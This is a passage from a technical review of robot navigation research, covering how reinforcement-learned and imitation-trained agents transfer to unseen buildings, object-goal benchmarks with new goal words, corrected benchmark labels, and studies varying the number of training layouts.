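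Each map's score was its intersection over union, the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the total area the two cover. The average was 32.5% for the trained agent's memory and 12.5% for the memory of an untrained network that was moved along the same paths. The decoder also filled in patterns it had learned. For example, when an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall opposite, as in a corridor. But it had the same chance to learn such patterns in both conditions, so the difference must come from what the trained agent stored.

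The maps are rough, and the finding may not apply to agents that can see. When the researchers repeated the decoding with a depth agent, the trained memory scored slightly worse than the untrained one on intersection over union (40.1% against 42.9%) but better on another measure. They suspect that an agent that can see obstacles has less need to remember them.

The researchers also trained blind agents in a single building each, with coordinates that stayed the same from one episode to the next. These agents didn't need a general method, so they memorised the shortest paths. They succeeded 100% of the time in their own building, but 0% of the time elsewhere. Training in many buildings, with coordinates that reset at each new starting point, made such memorising useless.

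### Layout transfer without concepts

Reinforcement learning can therefore train agents that transfer well to new building layouts. The agents had no map of the buildings, and even one that could detect obstacles only when a step failed reached nearly every goal.

The blind agents also show that success at this task is weak evidence of concept transfer. They could not have recognised any room or object, yet they arrived about as often as agents with cameras. Sight mainly made the routes shorter. In the DD-PPO study, blind and depth agents did similarly well on short trips, but on trips of 20 to 25 m the SPL was about 0.3 for the blind agent and 0.95 for the depth agent. An agent can use depth to find shorter routes around obstacles without knowing what the obstacles are.

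The mid-level study provides more direct evidence by comparing 24 kinds of visual feature on two tasks, reaching coordinates and finding a wooden crate. Features for classifying objects helped most with finding the crate, while geometric features, such as the orientation of surfaces, helped most with reaching coordinates. A feature's rank on one task barely predicted its rank on the other. An agent could thus score nearly 100% on PointGoal and still lack what it needs to find a named object.

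### Why agents did better in buildings than in mazes

These results look very different from those of Dhiman and colleagues, whose agent found goals in new mazes but was no faster at finding them again. The likely reasons are longer training, a goal direction that the agent always knows, and buildings with fewer dead ends.

More training helped within PointGoal, as the comparison with SLAM shows, but it can't fully explain why PointGoal agents did better in new buildings than maze agents did in new mazes. The DD-PPO agent reached 90% of its peak performance after 100 million steps. Jestel and colleagues trained their robot for just as long and also gave it the direction and distance of its goal, but their maze specialist succeeded on only 75.1% of new mazes. The number of layouts doesn't explain the difference either. One DD-PPO agent trained in only 72 buildings and succeeded in 97% of test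 episodes, whereas Cobbe and colleagues needed about 128,000 mazes to close the generalisation gap.

A PointGoal agent knows the direction of its goal and can tell after every step whether it has come closer in a straight line, whereas Dhiman's agent had to search for its goal. The SPL of 0.15 without the position sensor shows that agents depend heavily on this information, although removing the sensor also makes it harder for an agent to remember where it has been. The results of the program that simply walks towards the goal show that knowing the direction isn't enough by itself.

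The evidence that dead ends matter is indirect but fairly strong. An agent without a map can stay within a few per cent of the shortest path only if the building's layout rarely leads it into a wrong turn. In a random maze, even an ideal agent would have to try some dead ends. Jestel's results point the same way, since the graph specialist did far better on new graph maps than the maze specialist did on new mazes, although both had the same training and goal information. Wijmans and colleagues also saw their agent take poor routes when the shortest path was much longer than the straight line to the goal, though it usually arrived.

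The most plausible explanation is that in ordinary buildings the direction of the goal is a good guide to the route, and that long training teaches an agent to handle the exceptions. None of these studies tested this directly by putting one agent, with the same position sensor, into both buildings and large mazes.

The blind agents' memory of a first trip made a second trip shorter, an improvement that Dhiman's agent did not show. But a second agent, trained to use that memory, made the shorter trip, so the result doesn't show that the original agent would have found its way back faster.

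### Noisy sensors and real robots

A real robot has no perfect position sensor indoors, and its wheels slip. Agents' success rate fell from 99.6% under ideal conditions to 0.3% with realistic noise and no position sensor, according to Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation*.

Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022), in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, traced nearly all of this drop to the missing position. When they kept the noise in the camera and the movements but gave the agent its true position, it succeeded in 99.8% of episodes in unseen Gibson buildings. They then replaced the true position with one estimated by visual odometry, using a network that estimates from two successive images how far the agent has moved and turned. They trained this network by supervised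 learning on 5 million image pairs. With it, the agent succeeded in 96.0% of the same episodes and 94% of those in the Habitat Challenge's test set.

On Matterport3D, success fell by about 5 points to 94.4% when the agent was given its true position, and by about 17 points to 79.4% when its position was estimated. Partsey and colleagues conclude that the policy transfers well but the odometry does not. Longer trips may account for part of the larger drop, because small errors in each estimate add up.

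They also ran the system on a real robot without further training. It succeeded in only one of nine episodes, but on average it covered 92% of the distance to the goal. It avoided obstacles well, and most of its failures came from stopping outside the permitted radius. The more recent real-robot trials by Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues were about as small.

In *Macro-Action Topological Navigation under Noisy Localization using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), noise still lowers scores. On a related target-finding task, the agent succeeds 92.7% of the time when it has to estimate its position and 100% when it knows it. Some of these successes were lucky, because the agent got stuck, gave up and declared the target found while happening to be close enough. Excluding them lowers success to 85.4% with an estimated position and 96.9% with a known one. For a version that apparently chose its high-level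 moves at random, success falls from 83.5% to 54.1%, so the usual success rate greatly overstated how well that version performed.

The noise-free task now attracts little research. Partsey and colleagues described it as largely solved in 2022, and Liu and colleagues treat navigation to given coordinates as a simpler problem that large-scale reinforcement learning has dealt with. Current work focuses more on realistic sensing. For example, *LoGoPlanner* (2025) describes a system that estimates its own position from colour and depth images, and *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) trains real robots by imitation with a noisy goal signal.

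PointGoal has also become one function of larger systems. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes a general navigation model, trained by supervised learning, that has PointGoal as one of its modes. Its headline results cover tasks such as following instructions and finding objects, but not PointGoal. Other systems use a ready-made PointGoal policy for movement. *AERR-Nav* (2026) reports that its robot moved back and forth without arriving when the target point was very near or very far, so it adds a path planner that supplies intermediate points for distant targets. In *Memory Over Maps* (2026), a policy trained with DD-PPO navigates to an object after another component has located it.

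## Tests in unseen homes when the goal is a named object

A blind agent can reach a position in an unseen building because it always has the direction and distance of its goal. An agent told to find a toilet doesn't have this information, so it has to guess where one is likely to be, recognise it when it comes into view, and stop beside it. Robohub's *Visual navigation to objects in real homes* (2023) notes that most people looking for a toilet would try the hallway first, because a hallway is likely to lead to one. An agent with the same habit should find a toilet faster, provided it can recognise one.

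Object-goal navigation can therefore test concept transfer as well as layout transfer. How much it tests each depends on which words name the goals and how long the agent has to search.

### New homes and new goal words

Earlier benchmarks typically had 6 to 21 goal categories and used the same ones in training and testing. They tested whether an agent could find a familiar kind of object in a new home, but not whether it could find a kind it had never had to look for. *HM3D-OVON* (Yokoyama, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark with 379 categories in 181 scanned homes. Agents train in 145 of the homes and are tested in the other 36. The object labels come from an existing collection that covers 142,646 objects in 216 spaces (*Habitat Matterport 3D Semantics Dataset*, 2023).

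The benchmark has three sets of test goals:

- The seen set has 79 categories that also served as goals in training.
- The synonym set has 50 new categories that are close in meaning to a training category, as "sofa" is to "couch".
- The unseen set has 49 new categories that are not close to any training category.

A language model scored how similar two category names are. It compared only the names, so an object in the unseen set may still look much like one from training.

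All three sets use the same 36 homes, so if an agent does worse on the unseen set, the floor plans can't be the reason. In the notation *c* = (*a*, *ℓ*, *g*), only the goal *g* differs between the sets. Each episode starts 1 to 30 m from the nearest goal object, on the same floor, and the agent has 500 steps to stop within 1 m of it.

According to *EffiNav* (2026), this benchmark puts more weight on the variety of goals than on navigation, and some of its goals, such as fireplaces and window frames, are easy to reach. A high score is therefore better evidence that an agent can recognise objects than that it can search for them.

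### What reinforcement learning achieved

Yokoyama and colleagues trained several agents with the same network and a colour camera. Two pretrained encoders, which the team left unchanged, turn the camera image and the goal word into lists of numbers. A transformer, a network that processes sequences, then chooses an action from the last 100 steps. Three of the agents differ only in how they learned:

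- The RL agent trained with PPO for 300 million steps. It earned a bonus for success and a small reward for every step that brought it closer to the goal.
- The DAgger agent trained by imitation for 150 million steps. It chose its own actions, while an expert program supplied the action it should have taken in each situation.
- The DAgRL agent started as the DAgger agent and then trained with PPO for another 150 million steps, with a reward only for success.

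The expert program moves towards the edges of the explored area, called frontiers, until a goal object is within 3.5 m. It then takes the shortest path to the object.

The team also tested two systems that use a ready-made object detector. VLFM builds a map, and a pretrained vision-language model rates which frontier looks most promising for the goal. The other system explores with the DAgRL policy. In both, once the detector finds the goal, a PointGoal policy walks to it. These are the success rates in per cent:

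| Agent | Seen | Synonyms | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 18.1 | 15.0 | 10.2 |
| RL | 39.2 | 27.8 | 18.6 |
| DAgRL | 41.3 | 29.4 | 18.3 |
| VLFM | 35.2 | 32.4 | 35.2 |
| DAgRL with detector | 38.5 | 39.0 | 37.1 |

The RL agent's success rate fell by more than half when the goal words were new, even in the same homes. The unseen objects don't seem to be harder to find in general, because VLFM, which never trained on the benchmark's goals, did equally well on both sets of goals.

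Adding a detector doubled DAgRL's success on unseen categories and nearly closed the gap. The agent's exploration must therefore work reasonably well for goals it never trained on. But the detector had learned from a far larger set of object classes, which may include the benchmark's "unseen" ones, so the result doesn't show that the agent itself can learn to recognise new kinds of object.

DAgRL's failures without the detector fit the same explanation. Between the seen and unseen sets, cases in which it ignored a goal object in view rose from 2.6% to 16.8%, and cases in which it entered the success zone but left and stopped elsewhere rose from 2.2% to 17.8%. Cases in which it never saw the goal stayed between 16.8% and 20.5%.

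### Reaching the goal without stopping

The object-goal agent in StopWatch, which walked past many of its goals, has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues measured this weakness more closely. They took a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model, pretrained on images and text, and trained it to imitate an expert program's demonstrations, with no reward at any stage.

They tested the policy on all 3,000 episodes of the unseen set. They also trained a second copy of the model that received a short text at every step, compiled from the true labels of the scene. The text lists up to 16 kinds of object in view and states whether the goal is among them and, if so, how far away it is. The table shows how the episodes ended, in per cent:

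| Outcome | Camera only | Camera and true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Came within 0.25 m and succeeded | 52.3 | 89.3 |
| Came within 0.25 m, stopped in the wrong place | 6.1 | 0 |
| Came within 0.25 m, never stopped | 17.9 | 4.6 |
| Never came that close, stopped elsewhere | 16.9 | 0 |
| Never came that close, ran out of steps | 6.8 | 6.1 |

In 24% of episodes, the camera-only policy reached a goal but still failed. The labels fixed most of these failures. They also eliminated the episodes in which the agent stopped elsewhere before reaching the goal, presumably because it mistook another object for the goal. This raised the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal from 76% to 94%.

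If the labels had helped only after arrival, success would have risen to about 73%. The other 17 points came from searches that no longer ended too early. Ending a search too early and failing after arrival are both failures to recognise the goal, so they support Liu and colleagues' diagnosis. Because some searches ended too early, the 76% figure also understates how well the policy could search.

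Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between searching and stopping to what the demonstrations contain. The expert explores the same way for every goal until the goal comes into view. A policy that copies this can search for a towel as well as for a chair, even if no demonstration had a towel as its goal. Stopping requires the policy to recognise the goal and judge its distance, but each demonstration contains only one stop, always at an object from a training category.

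But this kind of search uses no knowledge of where people keep things. The expert heads for unexplored space whether it is looking for a bed or a towel, and it succeeds in 96% of episodes under the team's corrected scoring. With 500 steps and a goal on the same floor, thorough exploration is nearly always enough. Knowing that towels are usually in bathrooms would mainly shorten the route. The final StopWatch policy, when given true labels, succeeded in 91.6% of the corrected episodes but had an SPL of 0.49. Its score was 0.68 when measured against the expert's route instead of the shortest path.

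StopWatch has no access to true labels at test time. A separate perception model writes the text, and a policy reads it. On the corrected unseen set, this system succeeded in 69.6% of episodes, compared with 63.6% for a policy without the text. When a single model both wrote the text and chose the actions, success fell to 50.7%.

To measure how much perception errors reduced success, the team replaced the predicted text with true information in stages. Correct distances raised success from 69.6% to 78.6%, and adding correct lists of objects raised it to 91.6%. The perception model most often missed small or thin objects, such as hangers, bottles and books. Replacing that model with GPT-6 Astra, a much larger general-purpose model, while keeping the distances correct raised success from 78.6% to 81.4%, but each step took about nine times as long.

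### Faulty labels in the benchmark

The official scoring counts a stop as correct only if the object's label matches the goal word. The labels in the scans have no shared naming convention, so an agent told to find a couch fails if it stops at one labelled "sofa". Some objects have no label, and others have the wrong one.

Liu and colleagues merged 2,408 labels into 540 classes and accepted any object of the right class. They checked labels against images by hand and dropped goals that were repeatedly mislabelled in a given home. Dropping these goals, along with a few episodes that had no reachable goal, removed 23% of the unseen set and 35% of the seen set.

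They then tested several systems under both scoring rules. One was *LightNav-0* (2026), a navigation model built on a pretrained vision-language model. It trained first by imitation, including DAgger, and then by reinforcement learning. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Agent | Seen, official | Unseen, official | Seen, corrected | Unseen, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgRL | 44.8 | 21.0 | 60.7 | 26.0 |
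| VLFM | 40.0 | 39.0 | 53.6 | 52.8 |
| LightNav-0 | 52.0 | 47.5 | 67.4 | 60.8 |
| StopWatch | 60.4 | 53.9 | 77.6 | 69.6 |
| StopWatch with true labels | 79.6 | 72.6 | 92.8 | 91.6 |

On the unseen set, the correction added 5 points for DAgRL, 16 for StopWatch and 19 for the version with true labels. A better agent makes more correct stops, so the official scoring wrongly rejects more of them. Even the expert, which has access to the true labels, scores only 72% under the official rules, so an official score of 54% is closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

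The correction also clarifies the effect of new goal words. It widened DAgRL's gap between seen and unseen categories from 24 to 35 points, but shrank the gap for StopWatch with true labels from 7 points to 1. An agent given the correct labels for what it sees does almost equally well with familiar and unfamiliar goals.

The team that corrected the benchmark also built StopWatch, the system that leads it, and removing episodes changes the test as well as the scoring. But the systems in the table rank in the same order under both rules, so the correction didn't produce StopWatch's lead.

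### How far the diagnosis applies to agents trained by reward

The StopWatch policy learned to stop from one example per demonstration. An agent trained by reinforcement learning gets feedback on its mistakes, because it misses the success reward whenever it stops at the wrong object or walks past the right one, so it should learn more about stopping from the same number of episodes.

However, all of this feedback concerns the training categories. If "towel" is never a goal, recognising a towel never affects the agent's reward. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce the same weakness as imitation, though for a slightly different reason.

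The results are consistent with this. The success rate of Yokoyama and colleagues' RL agent fell about as much on unseen categories as DAgRL's did, and DAgRL often ignored or left goals it had reached. In the corrected unseen episodes, LightNav-0, which was also trained partly by reward, came within 0.25 m of the goal almost as often as StopWatch (75.7% against 77.4%). But it reached the goal and then stopped in the wrong place in 10.3% of episodes, compared with 3.6% for StopWatch.

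Search learned purely from reward is less certain to carry over to new goal words. An agent rewarded for getting closer to its goal can learn a different search for each category, such as heading for bathrooms when the word is "toilet". Given an unfamiliar word, it might not have learned a useful way to search. DAgRL's search did carry over, but DAgRL had started by copying an expert that ignores the goal word while exploring. The team did not break down the reward-only agent's failures, so we don't know how many were failures of search.

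RoomNav suggests that agents can be worse at searching than at recognising objects. Its best agent had true object labels and didn't have to decide when to stop, yet it succeeded in only 35.8% of episodes. But it had only 100 steps per episode and far less training variety than current agents. A direct test would train two agents purely by reward, one with true labels and one without, and compare them on unseen categories.

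### Robots in six real homes

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, tested three systems outside the simulator. They ran each for 60 episodes on the same type of robot, in six homes that none of the systems had seen. In each episode, the robot had 200 steps to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed.

- The classical system builds a map, heads for the nearest unexplored area, and uses a ready-made detector to spot the goal.
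- The modular system uses the same map, detector and route planner, but a learned policy chooses where to explore. This policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulated homes, with a reward for getting closer to the goal object.
- The end-to-end system is a single network that turns camera images and detected objects directly into movements. It learned from 80,000 human demonstrations in a simulator, and some versions also had reinforcement learning afterwards.

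| System | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The scores of 77% and 23% come from two different policies. The policy that scored 77% had trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, but it failed all ten episodes of a pilot test in one real home. The team therefore used a version trained only by imitation in the full experiment. That version had scored 48% in simulation, so its score fell by 25 points, not 54.

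The pilot test is more informative about reinforcement learning. Gervet and colleagues scanned the home so that they could run the same ten episodes in simulation and in reality. One policy, trained by imitation and reinforcement learning with the robot's camera settings, succeeded in seven episodes in the scan and none in the real home. Since the layout, goals and starting points were the same, the policy failed mainly because the real home looked different from its scan, although noisy depth readings and imprecise movements may have contributed.

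The team also concluded that reinforcement learning can make a policy overfit to the simulator, because a policy trained only by imitation succeeded in three of the ten real episodes, while its counterpart with added reinforcement learning succeeded in one. A difference of two episodes could easily be due to chance.

In the six homes, the end-to-end robot often collided with things, returned to places it had already searched, and failed to stop at goals it had detected. In tests with new goal words in familiar-looking scans, search carried over better than stopping. So that result did not hold when the images themselves looked different.

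The modular system avoids much of this problem because its exploration policy takes a map of labelled objects as input instead of camera images. Such a map looks much the same in a simulator and in a real home. The detector must handle real images, but it was trained on real photographs.

The modular system is the study's better evidence about reinforcement learning, since it differs from the classical system only in its learned exploration. It succeeded in 54 episodes and the classical system in 48. The team attributes three of the classical system's failures to poor exploration, compared with one of the modular system's. Most of the other failures came from depth errors or misidentified objects, which can affect either system.

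Robohub describes one episode in which the modular robot went straight to the bedroom and found the bed in 98 steps, while the classical robot took 152 because it went through the kitchen first. But in the 46 episodes that both systems completed, their routes were about equally efficient on average, with the shortest path about 73% as long as the modular robot's route and 72% as long as the classical robot's. The learned policy may have helped in a few difficult searches, but these 60 episodes provide little evidence that it had learned where people keep things.

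Modular systems have their own weakness in that they depend on an accurate map. When Yokoyama and colleagues added realistic noise to the simulated robot's movements and position readings, VLFM's success rate fell by up to 6.1 points, compared with at most 0.3 for DAgRL with a detector, which explores without a map.

### Search with little or no navigation training

Pretrained models can now do much of the searching as well as the recognition. In an early sign of this, a system built on pretrained recognition models in *CoWs on Pasture* (2023) matched the SPL of an agent trained for 500 million steps in scanned buildings.

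*ASENA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores under HM3D-OVON's official scoring than any official score in the tables above, except those of StopWatch with true labels. The system succeeded in 60.5% of episodes with seen categories, 65.8% with synonyms and 64.9% with unseen categories. A general vision-language model decides where to search and revises the plan as new images arrive. A smaller model, trained on recorded routes, carries out short movements such as going through a doorway or approaching an object.

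New goal words don't lower this system's success, as one would expect if the general model already encodes what the objects are and where they tend to be. These results still depend on a learned movement policy.

The same study also tested agents without any learned navigation policy, but on a different task. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs programs, read the robot's sensors and wrote its own code for planning movements. It had to follow written directions through a building, so it didn't need to guess where anything was. Cheng and colleagues used 100 tasks from each of two benchmarks, R2R and the longer RxR. These are the success rates in per cent:

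| Coding agent | R2R, no learned policy | R2R, with policy | RxR, no learned policy | RxR, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61 | 72 | 50 | 61 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87 | 88 | 93 | 86 |

The learned policy helped the weaker model, but the stronger one did about as well or better without it. With GPT-6 Astra, the policy mainly helped by halving the number of actions the coding agent had to request. A general model can therefore find its way through a building without navigation training if it has directions. The experiment did not test whether it can search for an object equally well without a learned policy.

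In another experiment, the coding agents kept notes and programs from one attempt to the next. Over ten rounds, success rose from 72% to 98% on R2R and from 65% to 89% on RxR. But every round used the same 100 tasks in the same buildings, and the agents could save earlier sequences of actions. Stored routes could explain much of the improvement, so it is not evidence of generalisation to new homes.

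### Pretrained knowledge as evidence about reinforcement learning

One could argue that we learn nothing about reinforcement learning from these successes. Wu and colleagues asked whether agents trained by reward learn to understand what a scene contains. In VLFM, StopWatch and ASENA, the ability to recognise objects comes largely from pretraining on images and text. The "unseen" categories are new only as navigation goals, since the pretrained models were probably trained on many pictures of towels. Finding a towel therefore doesn't show that such a system could have learned what a towel is from reward.

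But the RL agent on HM3D-OVON also had pretrained knowledge, and it still failed to generalise. Its encoders came from SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text, so their output should have contained much of what the agent needed to recognise an unfamiliar goal. A general rule, such as stopping when the nearby scene matches the goal word, would have worked for both old and new categories. Instead, training with reward on 280 categories produced a policy that succeeded less than half as often when the goal words were new. The encoders may miss small objects or represent distance poorly, but this would affect familiar categories too.

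A result that draws on pretrained knowledge is still relevant to reinforcement learning if the experiment isolates what reward added. DAgger and DAgRL can be compared in this way because they use the same network and encoders. Reinforcement learning raised success by 23 points on seen categories and by 8 on unseen ones. DAgRL trained for longer, but further training by imitation alone had already begun to bring diminishing returns. The two gains are closer in relative terms, with success rising to 2.3 times its earlier level on seen categories and 1.8 times on unseen ones. Some of what the agent learned from reward therefore carried over to goals it had never been rewarded for finding.

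## Studies that vary the number of training layouts

Agents that train in more buildings usually do better in new ones. But adding buildings makes floor plans, furniture and colours more varied all at once, as when Wu and colleagues went from 20 houses to 200, and it often increases the amount of training data. Later studies, mostly from 2026, try to separate the effect of the number of layouts from that of the amount of data.

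### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose a training set contains *L* distinct layouts, *V* versions of each with different looks or furniture, and *T* routes through each version. The total amount of data is

$$D = L \times V \times T$$

Doubling *L* while leaving *V* and *T* alone also doubles *D*, so any improvement could come from the extra data. A cleaner design holds *D* fixed and increases one factor while reducing another. For example, a study could compare agents trained on 240 scenes from 240 different houses with agents trained on 240 scenes from 30 houses, each in eight versions. If the agents trained on 240 houses do better in unseen homes, new layouts help more than new versions of old ones.

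An agent that learns from reward can practise in a scene for as long as researchers allow, so they can set the number of practice steps separately from the number of scenes. When an agent learns from recorded examples, each new scene adds data unless researchers use fewer examples from each one.

These experiments need a large supply of layouts. ProcTHOR, which Deitke and colleagues introduced in 2022, generates furnished houses from hand-written rules, and its best-known training set has 10,000 of them. *SceneBloom* (Liu, Qin and Wan, 2026) cites it as evidence that training in generated houses helps agents generalise across several kinds of task. Its houses have fared less well in later comparisons.

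### New floor plans against refurnished ones

The most careful fixed-budget comparison comes from Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *NaviScale*. Their object-goal agent learns by supervised prediction, with no reward. As it moves, it draws a map from above that marks obstacles and objects. A network guesses what the unexplored part contains, and the agent heads for the place where the network expects the goal. This network trains on pairs of partial and complete maps, so the team could produce training data without building any 3D scenes:

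1. They collected 24,000 floor plans of real homes from property listings and labelled the rooms by type, which took about 1,300 hours of work.
2. They cut 2,550 rooms, with their furniture and obstacles, out of maps of scanned homes.
3. They filled each room on a floor plan with a randomly chosen scanned room of the same type, rescaled to fit. Doing this eight times per plan produced 192,000 maps.
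4. They traced routes through each map and calculated what a camera would have seen along the way, which gave the partial maps.

The agent was tested in 20 scanned homes that had not been used to make the training maps. For a fixed total number of maps, using more floor plans with fewer versions of each generally gave a higher success rate than the reverse, and the advantage grew as the total increased. Adding versions of each floor plan also helped up to a point, but with all 24,000 floor plans, going from 8 versions to 16 left the success rate at 64.3%. Adding more routes through the same maps made little difference.

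This experiment isolates layout better than most. The maps contain no colours or textures, so appearance can't explain the result. Every map also gets a new random selection of furnished rooms, whether its floor plan is new or reused. The two conditions therefore differ mainly in the variety of floor plans, although a new plan changes the number, size, shape and connections of the rooms at once.

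The comparison is a less fair test of varying the furniture, because each new version reshuffles the same 2,550 rooms and never adds a kind of kitchen that the library lacks. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that rare arrangements stay rare however many maps they make. Their result shows that new floor plans help more than reshuffled rooms, but newly scanned rooms might also help more than reshuffled ones.

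They explain the advantage of floor plans by the time it takes to look around. An agent in a living room can see what else is there by turning its camera. To see what is in the next room, it has to find the door, go through it and perhaps come back, so a good guess saves far more time.

The overall benefit was modest. The same network succeeded in 59.6% of episodes when trained on 80 scanned homes, and training it on a set with 300 times as many floor plans added 4.7 points. A second navigation system gained only 1.7 points from the same change. Success rose to 70.9% when the researchers gave the agent true object labels at test time, so some of the remaining failures have little to do with layout.

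### What random room labels do

Lan and colleagues also tested whether it matters that kitchens on the floor plans contain kitchen furniture. They kept the floor plans and the library of scanned rooms but changed the labels that decide which contents go where:

| Source of the room labels | Success rate |
|---|---|
| People | 64.3% |
| A language model reading the room descriptions | 59.4% |
| Random | 44.2% |

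With random labels, a small room off the main bedroom may contain a dining table or the contents of a garage. The furniture within each scanned room still belongs together, but it no longer matches the room's shape or the neighbouring rooms. The 20-point drop shows that the network had learned these relationships from its training maps and that the agent's choices depended on them.

The 20-point drop with random labels seems to conflict with the result for the room graph of Wu and colleagues, which lost less than a point at 1,000 steps when they removed everything it had learned about which rooms go together. But random labels teach the network things that are false, so the agent walks to the wrong end of the house instead of exploring, as it would with no expectations. Correct knowledge is therefore probably worth less than 20 points. Random labels may also have changed how common each type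 of room was, which would lower success for a different reason.

In the middle row, agents trained on 24,000 floor plans labelled by a language model did no better than agents trained on 80 scanned homes. The language model mislabelled some of the rooms, which cancelled the benefit of having so many plans.

### New locations against more hours

*Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* applies a similar design to real robots that learn by imitation. Its training recordings come from an online game in which players steer small delivery-style robots along real pavements. The cleaned dataset contains 4,565 hours from 161 locations in 35 countries. The policy takes the latest camera image and a noisy reading of the goal's distance and direction as input, then copies what a player would have done.

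They tested it in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana, on routes divided into 30 segments of 30 to 90 m, and removed all training data from within 95 km of the test sites. A segment counted as a success if the robot came within 10 m of its end. Across all their experiments, the robots drove 125 km.

The researchers trained 21 policies for the scaling study. In one set of comparisons, they held the total hours fixed and spread them over more locations. In another, they held the hours per location fixed, so the total grew with the number of locations. In both sets, success generally rose as locations were added. More hours from the same locations had a negligible effect, and the researchers estimate that two hours per location were enough.

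They fitted a power law to the failure rate *E* as a function of the number of locations *n*. For a fixed total of 128 hours, it is

$$E(n) = \beta\, n^{-0.229}$$

where *β* is a constant. Doubling the number of locations multiplies failures by 2<sup>−0.229</sup>, or about 0.85, so it removes about 15% of them. To halve the failures, the number of locations has to grow by a factor *m* that satisfies

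$$m^{-0.229} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad m = 2^{1/0.229} \approx 21$$

The largest training sets in the scaling study had 64 locations. If the scaling law held beyond that size, halving the failures would take about 1,300 locations, eight times as many as the whole dataset contains. Cutting failures to a tenth would take about 23,000 times as many locations as the largest sets had.

Such extrapolations are risky. Each policy made only 90 attempts, three on each segment, which leaves a margin of about ten percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%, and there were only four test sites. The policies trained in eight locations did unexpectedly badly because that mix of locations made the robot spin on the spot at the Kenyan site. An exponent can also change as training sets grow. In the mazes of Cobbe and colleagues, failures fell by about 21% per doubling between 1,000 and 16,000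 mazes, then by more than half per doubling up to 64,000.

The same researchers also trained a separate policy for each test site, using 25 hours of driving from that site alone. These local policies tended to ignore the goal and repeat the route from their training data. That worked in Kenya, where the test route never passed the same place twice. In China the robot returned to a central spot several times with different goals, and it often set off along the wrong path. Across the four sites, the local policies needed an average of 1.86 interventions per 100 m of progress, compared with 0.86 for a policy trained on 153 other locations.

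A new location still changes almost everything, including the buildings, the ground, the light and the shape of the paths. The study shows that adding new places helps more than adding hours in old ones, but not how much of the benefit comes from their layout. It also tests a narrow kind of layout transfer. The policy has no memory and gets a new goal at least every 90 m, so it has to handle obstacles and junctions but can't search systematically or back out of a dead end.

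### Separate curves for buildings and data

The developers of *LightNav-0*, which trains by imitation and then by reward, measured how well it follows written directions when they reduced its training data or the number of training environments. These are the success rates in unseen buildings on the R2R and RxR benchmarks:

| Training set | R2R | RxR |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 68.5% | 73.6% |
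| One eighth of the data | 55.3% | 61.3% |
| One sixteenth of the data | 53.0% | 56.2% |
| One eighth of the environments | 51.8% | 52.5% |

Reducing the number of training environments to an eighth lowered performance more than reducing the amount of training data to a sixteenth. The last doubling of the data added only 0.8 points on the R2R benchmark and 1.4 on RxR.

The developers do not specify whether they kept the amount of data constant when they removed environments. If they did, the loss of variety alone lowered performance by 16.7 points on R2R and 21.1 on RxR. If the data shrank in proportion, a fairer estimate subtracts the drop caused by cutting the data to an eighth, so variety still matters but accounts for only about 3.5 and 8.8 points.

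On average, each doubling of the number of environments removed about 13% of the failures on R2R and 18% on RxR, compared with 15% for the pavement robots. The tasks, robots and training methods differ so much that this similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that slow improvement is not limited to one dataset.

### Streets in versions that look different

For agents that learn mainly from reward, the closest study is *UrbanVerse* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), which trained simulated delivery robots with PPO. The team turned 32 YouTube videos of city tours into 3D street scenes. Software estimated where each car, bin and lamppost stood and put a similar 3D model in the same position. The team made five versions of each street, with the same arrangement but different models, ground materials and skies, making 160 scenes in total.

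Policies trained on 1, 8, 16 or 32 streets, always in five versions, were tested in ten scenes that professional artists had designed without access to the training material. Success rose with the number of streets. With all 32 streets, it also rose as the number of versions increased from one to five. The policy trained on the full set succeeded in 41.9% of test episodes.

The number of scenes grows in both comparisons, from 5 to 160 in the first and from 32 to 160 in the second. The amount of practice may well have been the same throughout, because the team lists a single training length for all its policies. If so, the gains come from variety rather than extra practice, but neither comparison tests the two kinds of variety against each other with the same number of scenes. The most useful comparison would be between 8 streets in five versions (40 scenes) and 32 streets in one version (32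 scenes), which Liu, He and colleagues do not discuss.

They also report that failures follow a power law in both the number of streets and the number of versions, but four or five data points are little evidence for a particular curve. They also describe success as nearly flat at first and then rising sharply, whereas a power law predicts the biggest gains from the first few additions.

The number of training scenes can also be misleading. When the team cut each 200 m street in half, the number of scenes doubled to 320 but success fell from 41.9% to 32.3%, perhaps because longer streets contain more varied sequences of obstacles.

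Two further experiments had results similar to the failure of the local pavement policies. In the first, policies trained directly in the test scenes succeeded in only 26.5% of episodes on altered routes through those scenes, a lower rate than the policy that had never seen them. In the second, the team tested a wheeled robot on a real street lined with lampposts and parked scooters. A policy trained only on eight simulated versions of that street covered 24% of the route, and one trained on the 160 other scenes covered 73%, but neither reached the end. After extra training on the eight versions, the policy trained on the 160 scenes succeeded in 80% of attempts. The robot was tested on only one street, but the result suggests that training on multiple versions of the right layout is a useful addition to training on other layouts but can't replace it.

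The robot receives waypoints every 5 m. As with the pavement robots, the test mostly measures the ability to get past obstacles, and an agent could pass it without knowing how to search a neighbourhood.

### When realism matters more than number

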